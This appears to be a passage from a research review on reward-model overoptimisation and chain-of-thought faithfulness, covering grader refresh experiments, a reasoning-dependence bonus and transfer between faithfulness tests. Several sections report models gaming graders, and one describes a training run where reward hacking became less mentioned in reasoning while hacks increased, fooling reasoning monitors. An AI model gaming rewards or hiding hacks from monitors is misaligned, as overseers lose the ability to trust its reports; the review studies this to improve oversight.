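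The theorem is also a poor guide to how many reward models a developer needs. Its bound contains a factor that can be as large as e^(2m/λ)/λ, where m is the largest absolute reward. With m = 2 and λ = 0.5, the factor can reach almost 6,000, and offsetting it by averaging alone would take about 36 million reward models. Real ensembles may do far better than this worst case. The paper reports no new ensemble experiments and cites earlier ones as evidence that the method works.

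Raters' comparisons can also cause a shared error. If raters always choose one answer over another, even when they prefer it only slightly, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest collecting how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer.

### Refreshing the evaluator

As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score outputs unlike those it learned from. Developers can update it with fresh judgements of new outputs. Ye and Benton tested whether these updates are more useful with an expert's written feedback than with scores alone.

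The expert wrote an assessment of each output and then scored it. The researchers passed this information to the weak grader mainly by putting rubrics or graded examples in its prompt, or by fine-tuning it on the assessments. They then resumed training the policy, collected feedback on its latest outputs and repeated the process. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved.

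| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original grader, with early stopping | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback in the prompt | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on full assessments | 80–100% | 100% |

Prompting used about 30 to 50 times fewer expert judgements than training directly on the expert's scores, but for Haiku it did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Later rubric updates brought little further improvement in either setting. Fine-tuning was much more effective, achieving the full improvement with 3 times fewer judgements for the stories and 10 times fewer for the plans.

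For comparison, the researchers trained a version of the story grader to predict only the expert's scores, on as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update brought this grader back into agreement with the expert on current outputs, but the policy overoptimised it within 200 steps every time, so fresh data alone wasn't enough. With the grader fine-tuned on full assessments, the policy still achieved the full improvement with 800 steps between updates.

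The written comments seem to contain most of the information useful for training the grader. Another version, trained to write its own assessments using the expert's comments without the scores, did as well as one given a similar amount of training on the full assessments. The score-only grader's weakness may not come entirely from the missing comments, because it also gave its score without first writing an assessment.

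Ye and Benton also tracked the correlation between the grader's and the expert's scores within each prompt. The expert's score should rise while this correlation is positive, by an argument equivalent to the covariance identity. Higher correlations usually went with better results, but in some later rounds the expert's score fell even though the correlation was still positive. The argument assumes that training can change each output's probability separately. In a real model all outputs share the same weights, so an update can also affect outputs it wasn't meant to change.

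The expert's score is still a proxy. When the researchers trained directly on it for long enough, the policy collapsed into repetitive kinds of output, and they had to choose a cutoff by hand. The expert was also a language model, so it could score an output higher for an invented detail, and that would count as an improvement. The study has only one or two runs per method. It gives good evidence that richer feedback makes a grader harder to exploit, but the researchers didn't test whether the outputs were faithful to a source.

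### A reward for depending on the reasoning

Repairing a score produces a new score that training can raise in unintended ways. This can happen, for example, when researchers try to make written reasoning more faithful. Reasoning is faithful here if it reflects how the model reached its decision, whether or not a document supports the reasoning.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

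1 + 0.3 · dep for a correct decision, and 0 for a wrong one.

The term dep is 1 if cutting the model's reasoning short changes its decision, and 0 otherwise. The idea is that a decision that changes without the full reasoning must have depended on it.

There are only two possible decisions, so if a correct decision differs from the one made after the cut, the one made after the cut was wrong. The reward is therefore highest when half of the reasoning leads to the wrong decision, and reasoning that reaches the correct decision early earns no bonus.

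Cutting the reasoning also disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the reasoning's content. Without any reasoning, the original model spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. To separate this disturbance from the effect of losing content, Mendi and Bent replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Filler changed 40.3% of the original model's decisions, while cutting the reasoning halfway changed 27.7%. The remaining half therefore preserved some decisions, and the 12.6-point gap measures how much its content mattered.

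Training with the bonus didn't increase this gap. It was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs, compared with 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs that rewarded only correct decisions. The decisions didn't clearly improve either. Runs with the same reward differed so much that comparing one run of each could have made either reward look better.

Mendi and Bent explain that a model can earn the bonus by depending on whether reasoning is present, not on what it says. This is a flaw in the reward, but the experiment doesn't show the model learning to exploit it. Training may have had little effect. In the standard setup, every answer earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups of sampled answers, and such groups give GRPO no learning signal. More varied sampling reduced this share to about 3 in 16 but didn't improve the decisions.

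### Better scores on one test of faithfulness

Researchers use several tests of whether reasoning is faithful, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote several chains of reasoning for each multiple-choice question. The researchers scored the chains with one test, trained the model to prefer the most faithful chain, and then applied the other tests.

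Four of the tests alter the reasoning and measure how much the probability of the original answer changes. One cuts the reasoning short, one inserts a mistake, and one replaces the reasoning with filler. In these three tests, a larger drop in probability counts as more faithful reasoning. The fourth rewords the first part of the reasoning without changing its meaning, so the answer should stay the same.

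Training on one of these four tests improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Random changes would produce about 36 improvements for each subject, so there was some transfer, but not enough to rely on. Training on the inserted-mistake test lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases, compared with about 6 expected by chance, which by itself is weak evidence that the two tests conflict.

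There is good reason to expect such a conflict, though, because a model that changes its answer whenever anything in its reasoning changes will do well on the first three tests and badly on rewording. Combining two trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B had roughly this effect. On the science questions, the combined model's scores rose from 0.12 to 0.38 for shortened reasoning and from 0.15 to 0.38 for filler, but its average change after rewording moved further from zero, from −0.022 to −0.040. Reporting only the first two tests would have shown a large improvement.

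One test changes the model instead of its reasoning, by removing the knowledge behind one reasoning step from the model's weights and checking whether the answer changes. Training on this test transferred more consistently to other tests. It improved the scores based on altered text or on the influence of input words in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions. Sun and colleagues recommend it as the more general training target, but they note that there is no known correct measure to compare any of these tests with.

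### A penalty on what the model writes

Google had this problem by accident in a small training run, when a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features that indicate hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

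In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward, such wording stayed roughly as frequent. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change in wording, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce.

A model could avoid the penalty either by solving the task properly or by leaving out a few words. Leaving out words was easier because it required no extra skill.

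### What the successful repairs did differently

The medical agent's faithfulness reward and the training with missing documents both improved how well claims or answers matched the evidence. In both cases, the reward depended on what the search results or supplied documents contained, which the model couldn't change by rewording its output. A checker can still wrongly accept a claim, but finding such a claim is much harder for the model than avoiding the words associated with hacking.

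Developers can also pair the context-changing test with harmless changes, such as rewording the document or altering an irrelevant detail, that should leave the answer the same. A model then fails if it changes its answer after every edit, or if it ignores the document and misses a change to the deciding fact. Mendi and Bent's bonus rewarded a changed decision without checking whether harmless changes to the reasoning had the same effect.

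The filler test could reveal the failure because it wasn't part of the reward. Google could detect the silent hacks because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Adding these checks to the reward might improve it, but would make the checks less trustworthy as evidence, since the model could learn to pass them in unintended ways.

Developers can also make a check less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose between models. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a model, and each result has a standard error of 2 points. The best result will be about 3.7 points above the average through luck alone. Testing the chosen version on new prompts removes that advantage. But if the same grader marks the new answers, it will still miss the same types of error, so the team also needs a different kind of check, such as people comparing the claims with the documents.
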